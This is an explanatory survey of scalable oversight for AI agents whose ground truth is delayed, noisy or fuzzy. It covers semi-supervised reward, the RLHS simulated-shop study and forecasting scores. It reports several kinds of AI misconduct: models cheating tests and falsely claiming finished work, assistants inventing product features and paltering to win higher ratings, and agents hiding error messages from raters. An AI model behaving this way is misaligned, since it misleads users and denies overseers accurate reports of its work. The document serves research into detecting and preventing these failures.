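# Checking the reasoning of AI agents when the right answer is unclear, late or only probable

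## The problem, and where "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left it

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running searches and calling other software, and then gives an answer or takes an action. People mostly check agents by comparing the result with something they already know, such as the answer key to a maths exam or a set of software tests. But much of the work people want to give agents has no known right answer when somebody has to approve it. Researchers study this problem under the name *scalable oversight*, which means ways to supervise an AI system when fully evaluating its work is too expensive or too hard to do often.

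Suppose a water utility uses an agent to plan maintenance. In November the agent recommends leaving an ageing pump in service until April, when the regular contractor comes anyway. Replacing it now would cost an extra £30,000, a breakdown in winter would cost about £400,000, and the agent puts the chance of a breakdown at 4 percent. An engineer has to approve or refuse the same day. The expected loss from waiting is 4 percent of £400,000, or £16,000, which is less than £30,000, so she should approve. But if the agent misread the vibration log and the real chance is 15 percent, the expected loss is £60,000 and she should refuse. Even then, there is an 85 percent chance that the pump will still be running in April and the plan will look fine.

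*Ground truth* is the fact or judgement people finally use to mark an agent's answer or action right or wrong. For the pump, it is defective in four ways. It is *delayed*, because it arrives in April, after the engineer has approved the plan. It is *noisy*, because the result depends partly on chance, so good reasoning can precede a bad result, or the reverse. One surviving pump is only weak evidence for one estimate over the other, since survival has a probability of 0.96 under one and 0.85 under the other. About 25 pumps with the same 4 percent estimate would have to survive in a row before the record favoured that estimate by 20 to 1. It is somewhat *fuzzy*, which means that competent judges differ on it or that it has no sharp criterion. Two engineers with the same April report may disagree about whether saving £30,000 justified any risk to a town's water. Part of it is *never available*,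 because if the engineer replaces the pump on Monday, nobody will find out whether the old one would have lasted.

Fuzziness alone need not do much harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to say exactly how. Problems arise when human judgement on a task is systematically flawed, because reviewers then err in the same direction and their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

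In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists what makes a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. Fuzzy, delayed and noisy ground truth each remove one of these conditions. His example of a task that is hard to verify is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. The "law" is an observation, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because few of the tasks on record could have contradicted it. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them, but he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks struggle to become popular.

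### Rewarding the answer and rewarding the reasoning

Most of the methods in this field come from *reinforcement learning*, a way of training by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure makes whatever preceded a high reward more likely. The reward is nearly always a *proxy*, a signal that stands in for what one really wants to measure. In their survey *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) observe that proxies are easy to measure and optimise but often miss part of the true reward. In *reward hacking*, an agent exploits this gap to score well on the proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure.

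Current models still do this. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports from 2026. On coding tasks with no solution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These conditions are extreme, since honest work could never pass. They also made checking unusually easy, because the checker knew beforehand that any claim of success was false.

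An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models are usually trained with one: the model makes several attempts at a question, a program compares each final answer with the key, and training reinforces the entire thinking process behind a correct answer. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for this, each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so a correct attempt scores about +1.3 and a wrong one about −0.8. The +1.3 applies to everything in the attempt, including any mistake that happened to cancel out. A utility that trained its planner this way on April results would reinforce the misreading of the log in 85 winters out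 of 100.

A *process reward* is based on the steps of reasoning or research, whatever the result. Assigning one requires reading the *trace*, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and observations. The engineer can do this on Monday by opening the vibration log and checking whether 4 percent follows from it. This makes checking reasoning attractive when outcomes are late or noisy. The drawback is that the person checking must know what a good step looks like and can be persuaded to accept a bad one, whereas persuasion can't affect whether the pump runs.

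*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which process rewards, which supervise the steps of mathematical reasoning, worked better than supervising only the answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that such evidence comes mainly from maths and code, where a single step often has a checkable answer. Open-ended agent work often has no such labels. A separate argument for checking the steps of a deployed agent does not depend on training. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors, and because some actions are irreversible, the assessment has to happen while the agent is still running.

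No utility employs enough engineers to read every trace. The common substitute is a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's answer or reasoning. It is cheap, quick and available at night, but its grade is another proxy for the quality of that answer or reasoning.

### The office-cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave scalable oversight the form that later work still cites. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wanted to move the discussion of AI accidents away from superintelligence and towards problems that people could study by experiment. They named five: harmful side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, unsafe exploration, and behaviour in conditions unlike those of training. They put scalable oversight in its own category, in which the designer knows the correct objective, or at least has a method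 of evaluating it, but lacks the resources to evaluate it often.

The running example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a robot that cleans an office. It should throw away stray sweet wrappers and set aside stray phones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle the doubtful cases, but the robot can't ask about every object on the floor. The designer cares about how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result in detail, and nobody will spend those hours on every training run. So the trainers use quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Neither check would catch dirt under the rug, which a detailed inspection would find.

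In their discussion of reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues describe a related problem, "partially observed goals". Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the agent experiences its reward directly. But a real task is about the state of the world, here a clean office, which the robot can confirm only through imperfect perception. If its reward depends on how few messes it sees, it can do very well by closing its eyes. In principle, one can always construct a reward in terms of the robot's actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. Roughly, this would score the robot on how clean the office probably is given everything it has done and seen, so it would gain nothing by closing its eyes. But such a reward often involves complicated long-term dependencies, and Amodei and colleagues consider it prohibitively hard to use in practice.

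Even a proxy with a good record can fail once an agent starts to optimise it. A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain. Because of this problem, known as Goodhart's law, a quick check can't be validated just by showing that it agreed with careful inspection in the past, when agents were not yet trying to pass it.

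### Seeing the reward on one episode in ten

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly proposes to address the oversight problem with *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. An episode is one complete run at a task, and R(e) is the true reward of episode e. The agent sees R(e) for only a small fraction of episodes, but its goal is still a high average of R over all of them. In the simplest version, a predictor trained on those few episodes estimates the reward for the rest. Success then depends on whether the predictor is accurate on episodes whose true reward nobody checked.

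The crude alternative is to discard the unlabelled episodes, which the paper expects to make learning very slow. With a predictor, the robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" tracks the detailed evaluation quite well, and later that a check for visible dirt takes even less effort and is usually good enough. The paper calls *active learning* the most interesting variant. In it, the agent chooses the episodes on which to request the true reward. The paper also suggests that an agent whose real reward is the sparse but reliable one has reason to keep the easier checks informative, and so to leave messes in view. This holds only if the detailed evaluation would find a mess hidden under the rug.

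As a first experiment, the paper proposes showing the agent its reward on a random 10 percent of episodes in simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, to test whether it learns nearly as quickly as when it sees the reward on every episode. Results since then have mostly been encouraging. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people compare pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions.

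In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the 10 percent experiment with a language model. They trained it on 4,000 maths problems with answers and 12,000 without, and it averaged 45.6 percent on six maths benchmarks, compared with 45.5 percent for the same model trained on 45,000 problems with answers. According to the abstract, the partly labelled model won on every benchmark, but in the results table the fully labelled model is ahead on AMC and the 2024 AIME. As a proxy for the missing answers, they used the model's most common answer over several attempts at each problem. An unlabelled problem influences training only if the model's pass rate on it changes over time much as it does on the labelled problems.

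Much of that result depended on the filter and the labels behind it. Without any labels, the best method Yang and colleagues tried reached 38.3 percent, even with all 45,000 problems, and on a second model unsupervised training collapsed within tens of steps. This happens because training rewards the majority answer even when it is wrong, which makes the next majority larger and the model more confident. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the same pattern, in which accuracy plummets while the proxy rewards stay high, and finds that including some true labels steadies the training.

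Luo and colleagues gave true rewards on 20 percent of attempts and predicted the rest from similar past attempts. They reached 97.3 percent of fully supervised performance on a model with 3 billion parameters, but the predictions added little, because discarding the other 80 percent of attempts already gave 95.6 percent. On a smaller model, the predictions helped more and raised the figure from 89 to 96.6 percent.

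In their main experiments with language models, Luo and colleagues had the answer key and hid most of it. This design is right for testing whether an agent can learn from scarce labels, but it gives little evidence about tasks that have no key. They also tried rewards from a model judge and from human preferences, but left expert-graded mathematical proofs to future work.

The 2016 paper describes a looser alternative, *distant supervision*, in which people give the system aggregate facts about its decisions, or noisy hints, instead of judging individual decisions. One might tell a language system that its sentences should contain at least one noun on average. The water utility could similarly check a planner's estimates against its records. If 3 percent of such pumps fail each winter and the planner's estimates average 12 percent, the planner is wrong about some pumps, even if no one can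 say which. Amodei and colleagues caution that these techniques mostly assume independent examples, whereas an agent's decisions affect what it encounters next.

### What the scheme takes for granted

All of this assumes that a true evaluation exists and that someone can obtain it for a few episodes. The user of the office could spend the hours needed to do so. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, note that active reinforcement learning generally shares this feature, since the agent can always see the reward by accepting a penalty.

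When outcomes are noisy, the assumption still holds, but more results are needed. If only luck separates results from merit, enough results will average it out, which is possible for a utility with 25 comparable pumps but not for one with a single dam. Delay is a worse problem, because no amount of money can give an engineer April's results in November. A utility can still train its agent on past winters, so the assumption partly holds for training, though those winters may be a poor guide to the next one. The assumption fails for the person who must approve today's plan. The usual stopgap is to rate the plan before its consequences are known, but that rating is a proxy with problems of its own.

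When ground truth is fuzzy, it is unclear what "true" means. For office cleaning, it seems fair to treat the careful user's verdict as the truth, since the user is the one who has to like the office. The pump, however, will run or fail whatever the engineer thinks of the plan. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, approval does not indicate correctness, and training for approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. More hours from the same reviewers won't help, because averaging removes random error but not shared bias.

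Sometimes the only difficulty is that no one person knows enough. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks beyond any single expert by having specialists provide "complementary labels", which rule out an answer without naming the right one. It uses these labels to derive an unbiased estimate of how well a system performs. This is a clever way to make supervision easier, but it still requires the task to have a right answer.

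The assumption fails completely when the ground truth never arrives. Kazemipour and colleagues study a setting in which a *monitor* stands between the agent and its reward and passes on either the true reward or nothing. For example, when a human supervisor goes home in the evening, the task is the same and the reward is still well defined, but the agent no longer sees it. The mathematical result is that if even one reward can never be observed, the problem is "unsolvable", meaning that nothing guarantees the agent will find the best policy. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes this setting from the better-known one in which the state of the world is hidden, and calls a problem in which no reward is ever observable "hopeless".

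The remaining option is to be cautious. In their illustration, an agent has a snake to its right, gold above it, and either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold to its left. It can go in any of these directions, but it can never observe what happened on the left. Their algorithm explores for a while, then assigns the lowest possible reward to whatever it still has not seen. It therefore takes the gold, even if the treasure is on the left. They prove that the algorithm converges to the best policy for that worst case.

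The theorem is limited because it assumes a truthful monitor, which may withhold the reward but never reports a false one. A reviewer with a systematic bias does report false rewards, so the guarantee doesn't cover fuzzy ground truth. Planning for the worst case also means giving up a lot. For the pump, data from other pumps can partly fill the gap. But Bowkis and colleagues ask whether a very capable AI system would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious harm, and there is no similar data for that question because nobody can safely run the test.

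### Agents that reward other agents

The third approach to oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is *hierarchical reinforcement learning*. A top-level agent takes a few abstract actions over long stretches of time and receives rewards just as rarely. It delegates each action to sub-agents and gives them a synthetic reward for completing their part. The sub-agents may delegate further. The top agent can learn from very sparse rewards because it doesn't need to master the details, and the sub-agents get plenty of feedback from the agent above them. The paper describes the approach as especially promising because real evaluation is needed only at the top.

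"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges in a footnote that sub-agents may take actions that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may not serve the human's. It calls this "an intriguing analogy" but doesn't explore it further. The problem is now a practical one because language-model agents routinely delegate, and every layer of delegation adds another proxy, of which the human sees only the last.

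Suppose the maintenance planner hands the vibration log to a sub-agent and rewards it for a short, clear summary. Including one odd reading would make the summary longer and less clear, so the sub-agent leaves it out. The planner's 4 percent then follows correctly from the summary it received. The engineer can check every step of the planner's trace and find nothing wrong. To discover the missing reading, she would have to open the sub-agent's trace and compare it with the log, and in a larger system she would have hundreds of such traces to check. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents and sub-agents may interact too fast for any supervisor to follow, and that a rollback is no use once an action is irreversible.

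A second sub-agent could read the log as a check. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggests two related defences against reward hacking. One is to use several different reward functions at once, though some bad behaviours may fool all of them. The other is to make the reward function an agent that looks for ways the first agent cheats, which resembles the later idea of having two agents argue before a weaker judge. The checking agent has to be more powerful, in a somewhat subtle sense, than the agent it checks. Two sub-agents that run on the same model, and share a tendency to write tidy summaries, may well leave out the same reading. Such *correlated errors* make agreement between agents weaker evidence than it seems.

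## Advice rated before its consequences are known

People often rate a chatbot's advice as soon as the conversation ends. A shopper might give the assistant five stars, order the television it recommended, and discover a week later that the set lacks the one feature she needed. Developers who train an assistant on such ratings reward it for pleasing people who haven't yet tried its advice. The shopper does eventually find out whether the television suits her, so researchers can measure how much her early rating differs from the later benefit.

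The usual training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which Christiano and colleagues used on Atari games. For chatbots, people compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and training makes replies with high predicted scores more likely. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes that this treats preferences as stable judgements that people can make on the spot, which can mislead when the consequences come later. Developers have also trained models on live users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that this raised positive feedback in live tests but also created ways to game the reward. The increase doesn't show that users were better off, because the model was trained to get that kind of feedback.

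### A shop with a hidden table

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop where the experimenters know immediately whether a purchase was good. Each conversation is about one of ten product categories, such as televisions. The shop offers three options, each with a price and eight features, which its records list as present, absent or unspecified. The assistant can see these records, but the customer can see at most the prices and has to ask about everything else. She must have one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions she also wants the lowest price.

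The true benefit, or *utility*, is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that fails her requirement. If her purchase meets the requirement, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. In one example, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while B costs $1,010 and has no resolution listed. If B turns out not to have 8K, buying it scores −1, buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

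A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, and no people took part in the training. The model talked to the assistants of two stores, then picked the store whose service it found more satisfactory. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the results on 1,200 further scenarios. The assistants were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The simulated customer also rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to between −1 and 1 to compare them with utility.

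As a check on the simulated customer, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios. The model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its actions, such as buying or leaving, matched people's 95 percent of the time. With only ten scenarios, though, a model that agreed with the majority just 74 percent of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 20 tries.

### Higher ratings and worse purchases

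Satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 out of 1 and an average utility of −0.71, so customers would on average have done better buying nothing. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71 percent of them bought something that did not meet their requirement.

Those figures come from PPO, an algorithm in which the assistant keeps producing new replies and the reward model scores them. With DPO, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, satisfaction was 0.95 and utility −0.51. The results probably differ because PPO gives the assistant more chances to find replies that please the rater without helping her.

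The assistant got its high ratings partly by making things up. In the television example, a model trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K and was the cheapest set that did, and she bought it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such claims were in the same shop when the required feature of the cheapest item was set to present, absent or unknown. Before training, Llama-3-8B claimed the item had the feature in 20.9 percent of cases where the table left it unspecified and 11.8 percent of those where the table listed it as absent. After training, the figures were 84.5 and 67.9 percent.

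They also estimated what the model "believed" by asking it the question as multiple choice and recording the probability it gave each answer. After training, the model's claims to customers matched these estimates less closely. The estimates also got worse, but by less. So the model seems mostly to have stopped reporting what it had read in the table, rather than become confused about it.

Liang and colleagues estimated how much different kinds of misleading talk reduced utility. *Paltering*, which means saying literally true things that create a false impression, did more damage than outright falsehoods. The loss of utility from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 with training, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. A checker who marked each sentence true or false would miss paltering. These estimates are less secure than the counts of false claims, because a model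 judge decided what counted as paltering and human annotators agreed only slightly better than chance on such labels. The study also reuses the trained models from *RLHS*, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) had already given a theoretical reason to expect problems when raters see only part of what an AI system did. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages by redirecting them to a place where the user never looks. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or broke something and hid the message.

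Suppose a user values a failed installation at −5 and an untouched computer at 0. When she sees no error, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the assistant left the computer alone and a 20 percent chance that it hid a failure, so she values an error-free screen at 0.2 × (−5), or −1. A failed installation therefore scores −5 if the assistant shows the error but −1 if it hides it. Training would favour hiding the error, even though she reasons sensibly from what she can see and already suspects that the assistant sometimes hides things.

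Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which a system appears to do better than it does. They also define *overjustification*, in which a system gives up some real performance to make a good impression, for example by filling the screen with needless detail. They prove that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, a system that is optimal in the rater's judgment but not in fact must show one or both. If designers know how raters interpret what they see, they can sometimes infer the true objective from the feedback, but in other cases no amount of feedback is enough. The shopper lacks information about the future rather than part of the past, but in both cases the reward depends on a belief that the assistant can influence.

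Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models' errors harder for people to catch. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each computer program. After RLHF, the models were correct barely more often, but people approved their work 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. With a general reward model, the share of wrong answers about passages that people accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

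Many later papers cited this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious faults in the set-up. In the passage task, the stories used in training were cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86 to 88 percent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, training could mainly teach the model to sound convincing.

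Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with full stories, a newer base model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the information again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. Missing information therefore explains why the model failed to learn the right answers but doesn't fully explain why the original model's accuracy fell as its reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

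Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that real raters don't have time to check long articles either. The second point is fair, and it also applies to the shopper, who can't see the table. But it makes the experiment evidence about training with very little information, while the paper had presented it as evidence about standard practice. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the models they were shown, which the critique doesn't dispute. The objection applies less to the simulated shop, because its assistant could see the table and could have answered truthfully, even if only by saying that a feature was unspecified.

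### Showing the rater what happens next

To fix this, *RLHS* delays the rating until the rater has seen a simulated consequence of the advice, so nobody has to wait for the real one. Liang and colleagues call this *hindsight simulation*. The customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, as before. A *world model*, here another language model, then predicts the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K. The rater sees this prediction and the conversation before saying which service was better. The rest of the training is unchanged.

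With *partial hindsight*, the rater learns only a limited amount, as a real buyer does about the item she took home. This was enough to raise Llama-2-7B's utility from −0.71 to +0.18 under PPO, and from −0.51 to +0.18 under DPO. Average satisfaction was 0.41 under PPO and 0.35 under DPO, lower than with immediate ratings. Utility also rose in two other simulations, in which assistants recommended restaurants and online courses. A utility of 0.18 is still well below the 1 that a customer gets by buying the cheapest suitable item.

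The training also affected answers outside shopping. On a question-answering test that checks for made-up facts in answers, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before training, 0.50 after training on immediate ratings in the shop, and 0.58 after training with hindsight. On this test, hindsight therefore mainly prevented a drop in the score.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other with partial hindsight, on 200 people recruited online. Each of ten shopping scenarios had 20 participants, half assigned to each version. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the item or return it.

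| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two assistants by their first ratings would see almost no difference and might even choose the worse one. People who gave the assistant trained with hindsight a high first rating tended to have bought well, but the study found no significant relationship between first rating and utility for the other assistant.

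Participants in the study spent pretend money, a typical session took about five minutes, and the consequence of a purchase was a message on a screen. All ten scenarios came from the same shop. The study is good evidence that these assistants misled people to different degrees, but weaker evidence about how people would rate advice after living with a bad purchase.

### Why an imperfect simulator can still help

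It may seem odd that an assistant's own model could supply the future by which people judge its advice. The reasoning depends on whose beliefs go into the evaluation. Let *s* be the state of the world, including which televisions have 8K, and let *z* be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(*s*, *z*) is the utility she can expect in world *s* if she acts on *z*. An immediate rating and a rating after simulated hindsight both estimate an average of EU(*s*, *z*), but over different beliefs about *s*:

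- immediate rating: average EU(*s*, *z*) over what the customer believes about *s* after the conversation;
- simulated hindsight: average EU(*s*, *z*) over what the world model predicts about *s*, without seeing the conversation.

A false claim that B has 8K affects the immediate rating by leading the customer to buy B and to expect that it will be good. In simulated hindsight, only her purchase still affects the rating, because the world model isn't given the claim. The assistant therefore gains from raising her hopes only if the simulated purchase turns out well.

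Honest advice can still be rated above a lie when the world model makes many mistakes. Suppose it predicts the wrong outcome 20 percent of the time, whatever the assistant said. Honest advice that leads to a utility of 1 then has an average estimated utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1), or 0.6, and a lie that leads to −1 has one of −0.6, so the errors only narrow the gap. Liang and colleagues tested this by using the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, as the world model. It predicted outcomes less accurately than the 70B model, yet utility under PPO still reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the 70B model. This fits the finding in *Machine Bullshit* that training distorted the model's claims more than its beliefs, since a simulation depends on what the model can predict, not on what it tells customers.

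Some evidence from other tasks also suggests that agents can learn from simulated consequences. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) trained an agent for office work on a simulated set of applications. The agent scored 64.7 on tasks that needed two applications and 34.5 on tasks that needed three, compared with 60.8 and 28.6 for an agent trained on the real software. The simulation gave fuller feedback, such as a message explaining that a meeting overlapped with lunch, where the real software returned a short error message. The result comes from one model on one benchmark, and the consequences of office commands are much easier to predict than those of advice.

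How far ahead must the rater see? *RLHS* includes a bound on this. If each step's reward lies between *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub>, and later steps count for less by a factor γ each time, then a rater who sees *N* steps ahead misjudges the difference between two assistants by at most

γ<sup>*N*+1</sup>(*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub>) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. It covers only what happens after the rater stops watching, and it assumes that everything she has seen up to then is accurate. When a model has to predict 50 steps, that accuracy is harder to achieve than a small bound.

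### When the simulated future misleads

The argument for using a flawed simulator assumes that its mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's advice, which is not true if the two share a misunderstanding. Suppose the water utility shows its engineer 100 simulated winters before she rates the plan to leave the old pump in place. If the simulator misreads the vibration log in the same way as the planner, the pump will break down in about four of those winters instead of 15, and she will rate a bad plan highly. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for claims the model can predict are false, but it can reinforce mistakes the model doesn't recognize.

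An assistant could also regain its influence if the simulator were given the conversation, or a summary that the assistant had written. This is easy to prevent in the shop, because the table exists separately from what the assistant says. But an agent that keeps a company's maintenance records may be the only source of the information the simulator needs. Liang and colleagues did not test an assistant that could tamper with its simulator.

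The simulated people can also be wrong. *TellOnce* (2026) checked its simulated users against 790 points in real sessions with five AI researchers. Where a researcher had corrected the AI system, the simulated user recovered the preference behind the correction about 67 percent of the time. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that language models playing students with a particular misconception tend to drop it when they receive feedback and simply solve the problem again. A simulated customer that did the same would give up a false impression more easily than a real customer would, so training would underestimate the harm of creating that impression.

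Even an accurate simulator can leave out information the rater needs. Liang and colleagues report a failure case in which a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A ($950) and B ($770) both have them, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight says that only A does. The customer buys A, learns that the racks do adjust, and has no reason to complain. Her utility is 770/950, or 0.81, but the rater never sees B. *Oracle hindsight*, which reveals the full table of options, would show the rater that B also qualifies, though outside a simulation such a table rarely exists.

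The shop also has a simple definition of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in their preferences and tolerance for risk, so the same outcome can be worth more to one user than to another. Someone who asks whether to change careers may not know what she wanted until years later, and a simulator would have to predict her future values as well as her future job.

Developers could avoid the simulator by asking users again after they have tried the advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* argues for collecting judgements over time in this way. This slows training, although rewards based on real events that resolve later slow it too. Asking again also wouldn't catch the dishwasher error. A month later, the customer knows her racks adjust, but she still doesn't know she could have paid $180 less.

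## Forecasts scored after the event

Asking a shopper again a month later works only if she replies and has learned enough to judge. Forecasts of public events are easier to check. If a model says in March that a central bank has a 70 percent chance of cutting interest rates by June, anyone can look up the result in July. Several research groups have therefore trained language models on forecasting questions. They wait for the outcome, or use events that have already happened, and reward the model according to how close its probability came. The outcome is a delayed and noisy signal, but it is usually unambiguous, and nobody has to read the model's reasoning to score the forecast.

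### A score that rewards honest probabilities

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*. Her expected score is

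*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term is the same whatever she says, and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*. She therefore does best on average by giving her honest estimate. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. The plain distance between forecast and outcome isn't proper. If the true chance is 0.7, an honest forecaster is off by 0.42 on average, while one who says the event is certain is off by only 0.30.

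Another proper score, the *log score*, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event has a 2 percent chance, forecasting 0 percent instead of 2 percent adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, but the log score's penalty is infinite if the event happens.

No amount of skill can remove the term *p*(1 − *p*) from the Brier score. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and almost zero for tomorrow's sunrise, so two forecasters' scores can be compared only if they answered the same questions. Researchers also report *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The *expected calibration error* groups forecasts with similar probabilities and averages the gaps between each group's average forecast and how often the events happened.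 Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. Someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

### How many questions it takes to see a difference

Under a proper scoring rule, the better forecaster gets a better score only on average, and that advantage can take a long time to show. Suppose the true chance is 0.7 on every question, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.6. The first forecaster's score is better by 0.07 when the event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't. Her average advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13, or 0.01 per question, while the standard deviation of the difference on each question is about 0.09.

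Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average advantage is about 0.092/√*n*. An advantage of 0.01 equals two standard errors when *n* is about 340. Even then, the observed advantage would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. After 100 questions, the better forecaster would be ahead only about 84 percent of the time.

More generally, if the worse forecaster is off by *d*, the number of questions needed is 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*². An error of five percentage points instead of ten would take more than 1,300 to detect.

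These numbers apply to independent questions, and questions about the news often aren't independent. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a forecaster in 2023 who considers the next US presidential election a toss-up and has to answer many questions about politics in 2025. She could pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate were certain to win. If all the questions depended entirely on the election, she would score 0 or 1 with equal chance, for an average of 0.5, while an honest forecaster would score 0.25 every time. Picking a winner would give her a worse score on average but put her top of the leaderboard half the time.

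### Ten thousand questions from a betting market

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. For each question, they chose a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and asked for a probability. The reward was the negative Brier score. An answer without a readable probability earned −1, the worst possible reward.

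The model saw each question once, in chronological order. The researchers avoided further passes because, they say, a model that sees the same questions again after the outcomes are known overfits severely and in effect learns the future. In a second experiment, they mixed in about 100,000 questions that a program had written and answered. They then tested the models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. They mainly compared the results with those of the untrained model, OpenAI's o1 (a leading reasoning model at the time), and the market price at the moment of each forecast.

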